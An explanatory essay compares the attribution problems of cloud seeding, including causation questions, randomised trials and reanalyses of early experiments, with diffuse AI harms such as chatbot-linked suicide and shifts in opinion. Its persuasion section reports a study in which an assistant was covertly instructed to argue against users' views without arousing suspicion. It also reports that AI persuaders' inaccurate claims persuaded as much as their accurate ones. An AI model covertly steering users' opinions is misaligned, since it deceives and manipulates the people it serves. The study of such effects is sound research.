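# Governing technologies whose harms are diffuse and hard to attribute, from weather modification to AI

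## Cloud seeding and why its effects are hard to trace

Cloud seeding is the release of particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to increase rain or snow, or to reduce hail. It is the most common kind of weather modification, which is any activity meant to change how the atmosphere behaves. Water agencies, power companies and private contractors have seeded clouds since the 1940s, and dozens of countries have programmes today. But when a flood follows a seeding flight, or farms downwind of a seeding programme have a dry year, it is rarely possible to show that the seeding contributed.

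Tracing the effects of cloud seeding is a problem of attribution, which means tying an effect to a particular source. Attribution is hardest when the harm is diffuse, spread so thinly over many people that each loss is small or looks like ordinary bad luck. Some of the harms that people blame on artificial intelligence (AI) are similarly diffuse and hard to attribute. People have long tried to cope with this problem in weather modification, using experiments, lawsuits, liability rules, insurance, duties to report, bans and a treaty. Most of these have an actual or proposed counterpart for AI. One important difference is that an AI firm can keep records of what its system did and run the system again, while nobody can rerun a storm.

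### How seeding works

A cloud droplet needs a particle to freeze on, and where suitable particles are scarce it stays liquid well below 0 °C. Meteorologists call such water supercooled. If an ice crystal forms among supercooled droplets, the droplets evaporate and their vapour settles on the crystal until it is heavy enough to fall. It lands as snow, or as rain if it melts on the way. The meteorologist Tor Bergeron presented this theory in Lisbon in 1933, as Harper relates in *Make It Rain* (2017), a history of weather control in the United States.

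Seeding supplies the missing particles. Terry reports in *Meet the company making it rain, literally* (2026) that silver iodide has proved the best particle because its crystals closely match the structure of ice. Dry ice instead chills droplets to about −40 °C, a temperature at which they freeze without a particle. In warmer clouds, operators use salts that attract water, so that tiny droplets collide and merge into drops large enough to fall. They also seed thunderstorms to try to make hailstones smaller. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024) cites a World Meteorological Organization review, which found that the chain of events in cold mountain clouds is reasonably well understood but that there is substantial uncertainty about warm-season clouds.

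Cloud seeding can only bring down water that a cloud already holds and is not efficiently turning into rain or snow, so an operator has to find the right cloud at the right moment. This is difficult because supercooled water shows up poorly on radar, and a forecasting model may predict that it will be present but not where, how much or for how long.

Aircraft seed clouds by burning flares that release silver iodide, and some programmes abroad fire it from artillery or rockets. Ground generators also release it, using a trailer with a solar panel and a short tower. In Boise State Public Radio's *The GAO says better data should be kept about weather modification efforts* (2026), a technician in Nevada describes spraying a solution of silver iodide and acetone into a propane flame. The wind then has to carry the smoke up the mountainside and into the cloud. A generator may cost $50,000, and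 the owner of the best site may not want it there. Aircraft can place the particles better, but they cost more and may fly into icing conditions. Drones put no crew at risk, but US rules ordinarily keep them within 400 feet of the ground. By late 2024 the aviation authorities had waived that limit for one operator, up to 9,000 feet above sea level.

### Who seeds, and on what scale

At least nine US states had active cloud-seeding programmes in 2024: California, Colorado, Idaho, Nevada, New Mexico, North Dakota, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. State and local agencies there were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million, according to GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026). Utah's legislature, the largest direct state funder, approved $12 million in one-time money in 2023 and $5 million a year after that to increase the mountain snow that supplies 95% of the state's drinking water. In California,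 local utilities, water districts and counties spend $5 million to $7 million a year. The federal government spent about $68 million in the 1978 fiscal year, at 2024 prices, but cut its funding by the 1980s because the results were inconclusive.

These are small sums by international standards. Saudi Arabia reported spending more than $256 million in 2022, the first year of its regional programme, and China spent $2 billion between 2014 and 2021, according to one research article. GAO cites both figures but did not check them. The World Meteorological Organization counted at least 50 countries with active weather modification programmes in 2015.

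Funding for cloud seeding tends to rise during drought and fall when the rain returns, even though dry years offer the fewest storms to seed. Politics also affects funding. In November 2026 the Central Arizona Project, which delivers Colorado River water to Arizona, was withdrawing its money for seeding in Colorado and Utah amid a wider fight over the river, as Hager reports in *Arizona water agency steps back from project to boost Colorado River snow* (2026). Private investment, however, is growing. Rainmaker, a Californian company founded in 2023, seeds clouds with its own drones, mostly in Utah, and National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West’s Water Crisis?* (2026) describes it as a hundred-million-dollar business.

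In July 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric, put dry ice into a freezer holding a cloud of his own breath and saw it fill with ice crystals. That autumn he made snow fall from a real cloud by scattering three pounds of dry ice from a small plane. In 1950 resort owners sued to stop New York City from seeding clouds. In 1971 Congress passed what is officially called the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972. ENMOD, the United Nations convention against hostile use of environmental modification, opened for signature on 18 May 1977 and took effect on 5 October 1978. Tennessee banned seeding in 2024. By July 2025 three states had bans, and bans had been proposed in 29 others.

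### Three questions about cause

Quarrels about seeding often run three separate questions together:

- Can seeding change how much rain or snow falls?
- Did seeding change this storm?
- Whose seeding was it?

Lawyers call the first two questions general causation, whether a thing can cause a kind of harm at all, and specific causation, whether it caused this harm to this person. They worked out the distinction mostly in cases about drugs and chemicals. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual written for US judges, assigns the general question to epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. For example, studies from the 1950s onward showed that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, but they could not be used to identify which smokers with lung cancer would have stayed healthy had they never smoked. For the specific question, courts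 usually apply the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The remaining question, about the source, matters because a claimant who proves that seeding caused a flood still has to identify who did the seeding.

There is now fair evidence that seeding cold mountain clouds can increase precipitation, though by an uncertain amount. In a 2017 field experiment in Idaho, researchers followed the process from seeding to snowfall. Estimates of the increase range from 0 to 20 percent, and the World Meteorological Organization's review found the reasons for so wide a range unclear. Any estimate depends on how much precipitation would have fallen without seeding, and natural precipitation varies so much from storm to storm that a small effect can be undetectable. Averaging over many storms helps, but it takes years and money.

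People who complain of harm from cloud seeding are often outside the target area, where its effect on precipitation is much less certain. GAO found that some studies report a small increase in precipitation in these areas, while others suggest that a small decrease is possible. These areas also have fewer instruments, because nobody is paying for seeding to change the weather there. A farmer who blames a neighbouring county's programme for a drought cannot yet point to agreement on whether seeding increases or decreases precipitation downwind, let alone by how much.

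Even if seeding were known to increase rainfall by exactly 10% on average, its effect on a single storm would remain uncertain. Suppose a seeded storm drops 55 millimetres of rain on a valley. At the average effect, seeding would account for 5 of those millimetres. But similar unseeded storms may drop 30 millimetres or 80, and the effect of seeding also varies, so it may have added nothing to this storm or several times the average. Checking directly would require an identical storm without seeding, which doesn't exist.

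The but-for test makes this difficulty worse because floods have thresholds. If the valley's levee gives way at 52 millimetres, those 5 millimetres caused the whole flood. If it gives way at 40, the flood would have happened anyway and seeding only made the water somewhat deeper. Deciding which case applies depends on an estimate whose uncertainty is larger than the difference it has to resolve.

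The evidence is better for some storms. On 22 and 23 August 2026 Rainmaker flew seven seeding missions over the Kenai Peninsula in Alaska and found seven matching signatures on weather radar. Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) puts the added precipitation at 45 to 65 acre-feet, with a mean of 57.6, or about 19 million gallons. The matching radar traces are good evidence that the drones changed something in that storm. The evidence for the amount is weaker, because natural precipitation was still falling and the company had to estimate how much of the total to subtract. The company was also evaluating its own work. Katja Friedrich, an atmospheric scientist who worked on the Idaho experiment and whose published method Rainmaker adapted, told National Geographic that she was sceptical of the numbers the company publishes. Even if the estimate is right, an extra 19 million gallons spread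 over a landscape does not show that seeding flooded a particular house.

Operators also choose which clouds to seed. In the US Weather Bureau's 1948 trials in Ohio, seeding never brought rain unless natural precipitation was falling within thirty miles, as Harper recounts. Seeded clouds are thus often ones that were already likely to rain, so anyone who judges seeding only by whether rain follows will credit it with far too much.

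The remaining problem is identifying the source of an effect. When one aircraft seeds one valley, a flight log is enough. Identifying the source is harder in the Colorado River basin, where states at both ends of the river pay for seeding in the upper basin and the resulting snow melts into the same streams as all the rest. Two generators on neighbouring ridges may seed the same cloud. Air pollution also interferes by adding particles that produce many small droplets, which tend to stay aloft. Records of who released what, where and when can reduce the number of possible sources, and the federal reporting law exists to collect them. The spread of seeding makes the other questions harder to answer too, because, as one of GAO's interviewees warned, unseeded areas for comparison become more difficult to find.

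Comparison is even harder for solar geoengineering, a set of proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The federal reporting form asks for a map with a target area and a control area. Operators told GAO that the form fits their work badly, because particles in the stratosphere may affect the whole globe, leaving no control area. Legal scholars who study solar geoengineering already treat weather modification as a precedent for governing it. The US government does too, in part, since lawyers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which keeps the reports, concluded that the 1970s law covers both.

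### Two kinds of AI harm

The three questions also apply to AI, although they are not equally difficult there. Take a person who talks to a chatbot for months about despair and then dies by suicide. The general question is whether such conversations can raise the risk of suicide. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a newer edition of the judges' manual, describes the usual approach to such questions, which is to look for a change in how often the outcome occurs among those exposed. Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead, much as counting rain after seeding does, because people already in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. A chatbot may also steer some people towards help while harming others, so an average effect near zero could conceal both deaths caused and deaths prevented.

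As with a seeded storm, the family must show that the harm would not have happened but for the intervention, in this case the model's reply. Illness, debt or the end of a marriage may each have been enough to cause it. But the evidence can be far better than a meteorologist's. If the firm has kept the conversation and the version of the model that produced it, engineers can replay the same messages hundreds of times, count how often the model gives the dangerous reply, and test whether a more cautious version would have given it. This shows what the model would have done, but how the person would have acted after a different reply remains a matter of judgement, because their side of the conversation cannot be rerun.

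The source is usually easy to identify, because the account and its log show which product was used. People may still dispute whether responsibility lies with the developer that built the model or the deployer that put it into a product or service. Attribution is harder still if the person used several chatbots.

A slow shift in public opinion is a different sort of harm, and a widely used assistant could cause one by leaning slightly to one side whenever a certain policy comes up. Researchers can test whether AI-written arguments change opinions by assigning some people to read them and others not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that in experimental settings AI-written content can be as persuasive as content written by people. It is harder to establish whether a particular assistant shifted opinion in a particular country, and geoengineers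 face the same difficulty. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the same report, and those who don't still talk to those who do, so it is hard to find an unaffected population for comparison. The source of a shift is just as hard to identify, because newspapers, politicians, friends and rival assistants all influence the same opinions.

In the suicide case, the victim and the loss are known, and the dispute is over the cause. The opinion case has no identifiable victim. If one voter in 200 changes sides in an electorate of ten million, 50,000 people have moved, but no study could pick them out, and most would give good reasons of their own. It is also unclear whether any of them has been injured, since people change one another's minds all the time and nobody calls it damage. Harm downwind of a seeding programme, if there is any, falls between these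 two cases. The farmers who lost a crop can be identified, but none of them can tell whether seeding reduced their rain or the year was simply dry.

The difference determines which remedies are available, because a lawsuit needs a claimant and an insurance claim needs a loss. Even a shift in opinion can produce a claimant if it crosses a threshold. If 50,000 voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 100,000 votes, and in an election closer than that, the harm would fall on the loser. As with the valley behind the levee, whether that candidate was harmed would depend on whether a small effect, known only as an estimate, was larger than the gap.

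## Measuring whether seeding changes the weather

To test whether seeding works, researchers compare many seeded storms with many similar unseeded ones. The comparison is fair only if they assign storms to the two groups at random, as medical trials do with patients. One of the best-documented randomised experiments is Israel-4, which ran in the catchment of Lake Kinneret (the Sea of Galilee) from December 2013 to the spring of 2020. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment*, by Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, describes its design step by step.

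### How a randomised seeding experiment works

The researchers begin by defining a suitable storm. In Israel-4 a day qualified only if it met nine conditions, including a forecast of at least 2 millimetres of rain over the target area, a wind that would carry silver iodide there, cloud tops that were cold enough and an available plane. After declaring a day suitable, the staff opened the next in a stack of sealed envelopes to learn whether to seed. If they had known beforehand, they might have saved the most promising clouds for seeding, even unintentionally. The statisticians who prepared the envelopes put seven seeded days into every run of fourteen but did not tell the staff, who could otherwise have worked out the last few in each run.

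On seeded days, a plane burned silver iodide upwind and 16 ground generators released more. On the other days, the staff did not seed. Some experimenters use a placebo instead. *Results from the 1989 Exploratory Cloud Seeding Experiment in Illinois* describes how researchers dropped sand into half of their clouds so that the project's own scientists did not know which had received silver iodide.

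The last step is to compare the rainfall. The luck of the draw can still give the seeded group the wetter days, so researchers also need a measure of how wet each day would have been anyway. The usual choice is rainfall in a nearby control area that the seeding cannot reach. Israel-4 instead used the rainfall that a weather model, run without any seeding in it, forecast for the target area. The result is a double ratio:

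DR = (Rs / Ru) / (Cs / Cu)

Here Rs and Ru are the average rainfall in the target area on seeded and unseeded occasions, and Cs and Cu are the matching averages for the control. A value of 1.10 would mean that seeding increased rainfall by 10%.

In Israel-4, controlling for forecast rainfall greatly reduced the apparent effect of seeding. Seeded occasions averaged 15.77 millimetres of rain and unseeded ones 13.27, a gap of 19%. But the forecasts for the same occasions averaged 11.90 and 10.21 millimetres, so the seeded ones were expected to be about 17% wetter even without seeding. The double ratio, which adjusts for this difference, was 1.018, an increase of 1.8%.

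To find out how easily chance could produce such a figure, the statisticians redrew the lots 10,000 times on a computer and recalculated the ratio each time. It was higher than the actual ratio in 40% of the draws. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from an 11% decrease to a 16% increase.

### How many storms it takes

The width of that interval depends on how many storms the researchers compare and how much storms vary. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

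n ≈ 15.7 × (CV / δ)²

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of precipitation from storm to storm divided by its mean, and δ is the effect sought, as a fraction of the mean. With n storms in each group, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of CV × √(2/n), also as a fraction of the mean. An 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives n ≈ 15.7 × (CV/δ)², where the constant is 2 × 2.8².

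Suppose that CV is 0.5 and researchers want to detect an increase of 10%. They need 15.7 × 25, or about 393 storms in each group and 786 in all, which would take about 31 winters at 25 suitable storms a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but because the formula squares the effect size, halving the effect always quadruples the number of storms needed. Detecting an effect of 20% would take about eight winters, while detecting one of 5% would take more than a century.

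A control that has a correlation of r with precipitation in the target area multiplies the number of winters needed by roughly 1 − r². In Israel-4, coastal rainfall, which an earlier experiment had used as its control, had a correlation of 0.65 with rainfall in the target area, and the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85. In the example above, the first control would cut 31 winters to about 18 and the second to about nine.

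Real trials are no easier than the example. The planners of Israel-4 simulated the experiment on past rainfall and found they needed about 300 units (each one rain day, or sometimes two) to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. They expected 35 to 40 units a year and planned for eight years. By the same square rule, detecting a 10% increase would have taken about 1,200 units and at least 30 years.

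Small experiments can also mislead when they find a significant effect. With 50 storms in each group and a CV of 0.5, a measured difference must be about 20% or more to be statistically significant. If seeding really adds 10%, every significant increase from an experiment of that size will be at least about double the true effect. Experiments that miss the threshold attract less attention.

### Early successes and their reanalysis

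In the 1950s commercial seeding spread faster than the evidence for it, and some critics accused operators of manipulating their data. Partly in response, the University of Chicago set up Project Whitetop, which Braham describes in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*. His group worked near West Plains, Missouri, in the summers of 1960 to 1964. Each morning they used balloon soundings to decide whether the day was likely to have suitable clouds. Of the 198 days they chose, a random draw assigned 102 to seeding and left 96 unseeded. On seeded days three light aircraft released silver iodide for six hours along a 30-mile line. A radar and 49 rain gauges covered a circle 60 miles in radius.

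Overall, rain decreased on seeded days, but the statistical support was very weak. The researchers then sorted the days by cloud height. Rainfall seemed to rise by 68 to 100% on days with medium-height clouds and to fall sharply on the 85 days with the tallest clouds, both with strong statistical support. The decrease had a plausible physical explanation, since the Missouri clouds often held plenty of natural ice and adding more may have left too many crystals competing for the same water. But the researchers had chosen these height categories after seeing the data. Anyone who tests 20 subgroups where seeding had no effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the 5% level.

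The two Climax experiments, which Colorado State University ran in the Rocky Mountains in the 1960s, seemed much more encouraging. The experimenters reported increases of more than 100% in storms where the air about 5.5 kilometres up was no colder than −20 °C, and slight decreases in colder storms. This work led to the Colorado River Basin Pilot Project, which ran from 1970 to 1975, targeted more than 1,200 square miles and used up to 87 recording gauges, but failed statistically. Rangno (2025), in *Cloud Seeding History*, calls it the most ambitious and expensive randomised trial of mountain seeding in US history. In November 1975 a meteorologist on the project told the *Durango Herald* that he would reanalyse all the university's experiments, and Rangno recalls that the experimenters then began reviewing them too.

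Rangno became one of the field's most persistent critics. He and Peter Hobbs went back to the original records, and in *Further Analyses of the Climax Cloud-Seeding Experiments* (1993) they reported that seeding had no effect in the second half of the first experiment, after its control stations had been chosen. This objection is serious because control stations picked from data already in hand may have been dry on seeded days by chance, which would make the target look wet by comparison. They also found errors in how the experimenters had carried out the randomisation. They calculated that silver iodide from the ground generators was unlikely to have affected precipitation at Climax when the wind blew from the southwest, yet those storms had the largest reported gains.

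Israel's early experiments were more influential, because the country built a national programme on them. On each of Israel-1's 364 days between 1961 and 1967, a random draw decided which of two target areas to seed. Combining both areas, the experimenters estimated a 15% increase in rainfall, with a probability of 0.009 that chance alone would produce one so large. Israel-2 ran for 388 days between 1969 and 1975, and the estimated increase in the north was 13%. Israel-3, in the south, ran until 1995 and showed no benefit. Operators seeded the north routinely from 1975 to 2013.

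In *A New Look at the Israeli Cloud Seeding Experiments* (1995), Rangno and Hobbs argued that the two successes were "lucky draws". In Israel-1, rain was also heavier on seeded days on the coast, in the buffer zone between the targets, and in parts of Lebanon, Syria and Jordan. It is far more plausible that the random draw happened to pick wet days than that a relatively small amount of seeding changed the rain across several countries. For Israel-2, they found no effect under the experiment's original design. The 13% increase appeared only when analysts compared the north alone with coastal stations that were chosen after the experiment had begun and were unusually dry on seeded days.

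Other researchers looked for conditions under which seeding did increase rainfall. A 1992 paper, *Possible influence of desert dust on seedability of clouds in Israel*, divided the Israel-2 days by whether observers had recorded dust haze. It reported a 26% increase in the north on the 202 days without dust and none on the 182 days with it. Dust supplies natural ice particles, so the explanation is reasonable, but this division is open to the same doubt as those at Whitetop. Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010) reanalysed Israel-2 together with the decades of routine seeding in *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*. They found no net increase in the target areas, a conclusion Levin and colleagues later defended in a reply to critics.

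Seeding may once have worked in northern Israel and then stopped working, for instance because air pollution changed the clouds. Estimates of the increase in rainfall, based on gaps in the routine seeding when technical faults grounded the planes, were 6 to 11% up to 1990 and zero by 2002. No later experiment can settle whether seeding worked in the 1960s, because it can't recreate the weather of that time.

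### What the later trials found

The Israel Water Authority commissioned Israel-4 partly because of these doubts and partly because desalination had given the country an alternative to compare with seeding. The protocol guarded against most of the problems that had undermined earlier experiments. The statisticians chose the target area, the statistical test and its threshold in advance, left other questions to separate papers with stricter tests, and counted each day as seeded or unseeded according to the random draw, even if the plane never seeded that day. They made one choice later. For the final analysis, they replaced the weather model behind the control forecasts with one that had more closely matched rainfall on the experiment's own unseeded days, and applied it to every day of the experiment. They also disclosed that duplicate envelopes had led the staff to use four assignments twice,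 and reproduced this error in each of their 10,000 simulated draws.

After seven winters and 206 units, the steering committee calculated that an eighth winter had about a 0.003 chance of producing a significant result, even if seeding really added 25%. The committee recommended stopping a year early, and the Water Authority ended both the experiment and the 38-year-old seeding programme.

Israel-4 does not prove that seeding has no effect. An increase of 10% lies within the confidence interval. Benjamini and colleagues also note that seeding works best in clouds that are inefficient at producing rain, but they left out days with little forecast rain because seeding on those days would not pay. They tested whether the programme as operators ran it was worth its cost, not whether silver iodide can ever make rain.

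Wyoming's six-year pilot programme used two neighbouring mountain ranges with similar weather. When supercooled water approached, the researchers seeded one range and used the other as the control. The average increase over 118 randomised cases was 3%, which GAO notes was not distinguishable from zero. Physics Today's *Wyoming cloud seeding experiment modestly increases snowfall* (2014) reported a more favourable result, which came from excluding some of the cases. The researchers had judged the full set too small for firm conclusions.

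The largest recent figure from a randomised trial is for summer clouds in India. According to Science Chronicle's *IITM Pune demonstrates cloud seeding can produce rainfall* (2025), seeding around the city of Solapur in 2018 and 2019 raised rainfall in the following two hours by 18%, or 8.67 millimetres. The trial had 150 seeded and 122 unseeded samples. By the formula above, a trial of that size can reliably detect an 18% effect only if CV is below about 0.53, and rain usually varies much more than that between summer thunderclouds. The 18% figure may be right, but the result needs to be replicated.

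### Following a single seeding line

In January 2017, researchers in an Idaho project known as SNOWIE looked for a few storms in which the effect of seeding would stand out, instead of averaging over many. An aircraft released silver iodide as it flew back and forth along a track about 50 kilometres long, at right angles to the wind. The wind carried the material from each pass away as a separate line. Because the clouds were producing little or no snow on their own, less than 1 millimetre an hour, ground radar could detect the lines of new snow as they formed, widened and fell.

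Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, measured this snow on three days. On 19 January, a ground gauge collected 0.2 millimetres in the five minutes when two lines passed over it, and they subtracted half of that as natural snow. On 20 January, another gauge recorded 0.28 millimetres in the 38 minutes when the lines passed, and nothing just before or after. They used such readings to choose an equation for converting radar signal strength into snowfall rate, then added up the snow across the whole area. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the sum with many other plausible versions of the equation.

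| Day (January 2017) | Seeding time | Best estimate of added water | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19th | 20 minutes | 123,000 m³ (100 acre-feet) | 79,000–194,000 m³ |
| 20th | 86 minutes | 241,000 m³ (196 acre-feet) | 180,000–437,000 m³ |
| 31st | 24 minutes | 340,000 m³ (275 acre-feet) | 187,000–480,000 m³ |

An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot. These totals were spread thinly over a wide area. On 19 January, the snow averaged about 0.05 millimetres of water over 2,327 square kilometres.

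This is much stronger evidence that seeding can make snow fall than anything the statistical trials produced, because snow appeared where and when the silver iodide went and hardly any fell around it. The estimates of how much snow seeding produced are less certain. On 31 January, only one of two gauges at the same site recorded an increase as the lines passed. The researchers removed natural snow from the radar images by hand, and they acknowledge that the seeded clouds might have produced some snow without seeding. Idaho Power, a utility that seeds clouds to feed its hydroelectric dams, paid for the seeding aircraft and employed four of the paper's twelve authors.

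Researchers also can't use these three days to estimate how much snow seeding adds over a winter. The method works only when natural snowfall is light enough for the seeded lines to show, so it can't measure the effect of seeding in heavy storms, which bring much of a season's water. The yield also varied fivefold across the three days, from about 2 acre-feet per minute of seeding to more than 11, so multiplying by the hours flown would be guesswork. Arlin Super argues in the *Journal of Weather Modification* that experiments lasting an hour or so are convincing evidence that some seeding works under some conditions, but that credible seasonal estimates still require randomised trials. An atmospheric scientist interviewed in *Researchers quantify a seeded snowpack* (Derouin, 2020) similarly distinguished adding precipitation at one point from adding it over a whole river basin.

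The newest figures come from the companies that do the seeding. Rainmaker, the drone operator, told National Geographic that by its own estimate it had produced 143 million gallons of water, about 440 acre-feet, in operations early in 2026. It published more detail on its Alaskan flights that August, when its drones released about 374 grams of silver iodide from 19 flares. Rainmaker acknowledges that its instruments detected supercooled water only intermittently and that the tops of the clouds were already ice, so an unknown part of the precipitation may have fallen without seeding. Idaho Power, also reporting on its own operations, gives an average increase of roughly 10% for its November-to-April seeding. Even if that figure is right, a randomised trial would need decades to confirm it.

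### The verdicts of two reviews

The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, reviewed weather modification in 2003 and found no statistically significant support for seeding's effectiveness, according to the encyclopedia article *Cloud seeding*. In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office still called the benefits unproven, although SNOWIE had by then shown the whole chain of events from seeding to snowfall in cold mountain clouds. The two verdicts are similar because the progress between them was on whether seeding can work and hardly at all on how much water it yields over a season.

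GAO also found that press reports, official documents and even scientific papers often cite a precipitation increase of 5 to 15%, usually without its uncertainty. In one study of North Dakota's programme from 1977 to 2018, the average increase across nine cases was 3%, and in seven of the nine the study could not establish any effect statistically. A percentage can also make a small gain look large. If seeding adds 0.2 inches to a storm that would have dropped 0.1, the increase is 200%, but the same 0.2 inches added to a one-inch storm is 20%. The increase per seeded storm is also larger than the increase over a year, because operators do not seed every storm. Some of the added water evaporates or goes into plants before it reaches a reservoir.

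### Effects downwind

Few trials set out to measure effects outside the target area, so most of the evidence comes from experiments designed for something else and is easy to misread. In four of the five years of the Whitetop experiment, rainfall was lower on seeded days in both the target and control areas. Statisticians who divided the surrounding country into rings found that, on days of one weather type, seeded days were drier in every ring and 43% drier overall. Seeding may have reduced rainfall over a large part of Missouri. Alternatively, the random draw may have put more of the dry days into the seeded group, which is hard to rule out because the control area was also drier.

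The apparent gains in Lebanon, Syria and Jordan during Israel-1 raise the same problem in the opposite direction. Either a long-range effect of seeding or an unlucky random draw of days could produce a region-wide difference between seeded and unseeded days. Telling them apart requires a control area that seeding cannot have affected, and the farther an effect might reach, the fewer such areas there are. A forecast that leaves out seeding could serve as the control instead, as it did in Israel-4, but only where there are enough gauges to compare it with.

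Chemical tests help a little. Researchers in Israel found more silver in rainwater from the seeded area than at a station upwind, which is good evidence that the seeding material got into the clouds there. The same test at a farm downwind could show that silver iodide had arrived, but not whether the farm had gained or lost rain. The farmer's experts therefore have little evidence to present at trial.

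### Why operators seldom randomise

A utility that hires a seeding contractor wants snow, but a fair trial requires it to leave half of the suitable storms unseeded. If seeding works, the utility loses half the benefit for as long as the trial lasts. Leaving fewer storms unseeded makes the trial longer, because a small unseeded group gives a poor estimate of natural precipitation. In the example with a CV of 0.5 and a 10% effect, leaving one storm in ten unseeded instead of half would raise the total from 786 storms to about 2,180, which would take 87 winters.

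GAO found that some contracts require no independent evaluation and measure performance by inputs, such as the number of seeding operations completed. A contractor that evaluates its own work has an interest in results that will extend its contract, and a researcher told GAO that some contractors report only positive results. Operators also disagree about how to evaluate seeding, and radar or other instruments good enough for a SNOWIE-style study may cost more than a local programme can afford. Colorado requires a periodic evaluation by methods different from those in operators' annual reports, while Idaho requires annual reports that need not assess effectiveness. The federal reporting database, which GAO audited in 2026, also has gaps.

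Whoever pays for a long trial also pays on behalf of every other operator and water agency, since they can all use the result. Israel-4 went ahead because a national authority was funding the seeding, needed the water and had desalination as an alternative, so it stood to gain from either result. A contractor would lose its contract after a result like Israel-4's.

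## Measuring what AI does to a population

A cloud-seeding trial takes years because researchers have to wait for storms. Researchers who study AI can recruit thousands of people within weeks and randomly assign them to different systems. They also know the source of any effect, because they chose the model and wrote its instructions. But a trial covers only the people, tasks and models in it, while the harms people worry about would be spread over hundreds of millions of users, many of whom use several systems.

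### Persuasion in experiments and in everyday use

An AI model can change people's minds in a single conversation, and on average does so better than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) showed this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a randomly assigned AI model or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something other than politics.

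| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had picked the topics themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

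In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

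These participants had agreed to a conversation, typically 14 minutes long, on a subject they had not chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured what happens when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone version, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation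 about basic income.

The hidden instruction shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden instruction would have moved about 1% of the vote and the open conversation about 21%.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics in the last weeks to create more openings. Even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention was about 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat.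 Some users also noticed, and the treated group was slightly more likely to rate the assistant as biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is good evidence that the effect is small and weaker evidence that there is one. The result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for movement in the intended direction alone, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval reaches zero. For the ballot question, the interval runs from a 1.6-point shift in the wrong direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended one. An assistant that moved one voter in 200 would produce a half-point shift. By the square rule used for seeding trials, an experiment like this would need about 150,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, and this one had 2,566 at the final survey.

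The effect could be larger or smaller in other settings. The researchers chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it, so a well-known issue or a major election would probably be harder to influence. On the other hand, they changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could train the model itself to persuade. Participants used a mix of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the trial links the shift to the hidden instruction and not to either model in particular.

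### AI tutors and grades

The University of Maryland tested an AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their classes in autumn 2025, while the other 15 taught without it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found that among sections of the same course, students with access had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without it. A drop that large would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, and the difference was only weakly significant.

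But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If that 15% accounted for the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to put an average student in the bottom 3%. Bartanen concludes that if the effect is real, access must have lowered grades in some other way.

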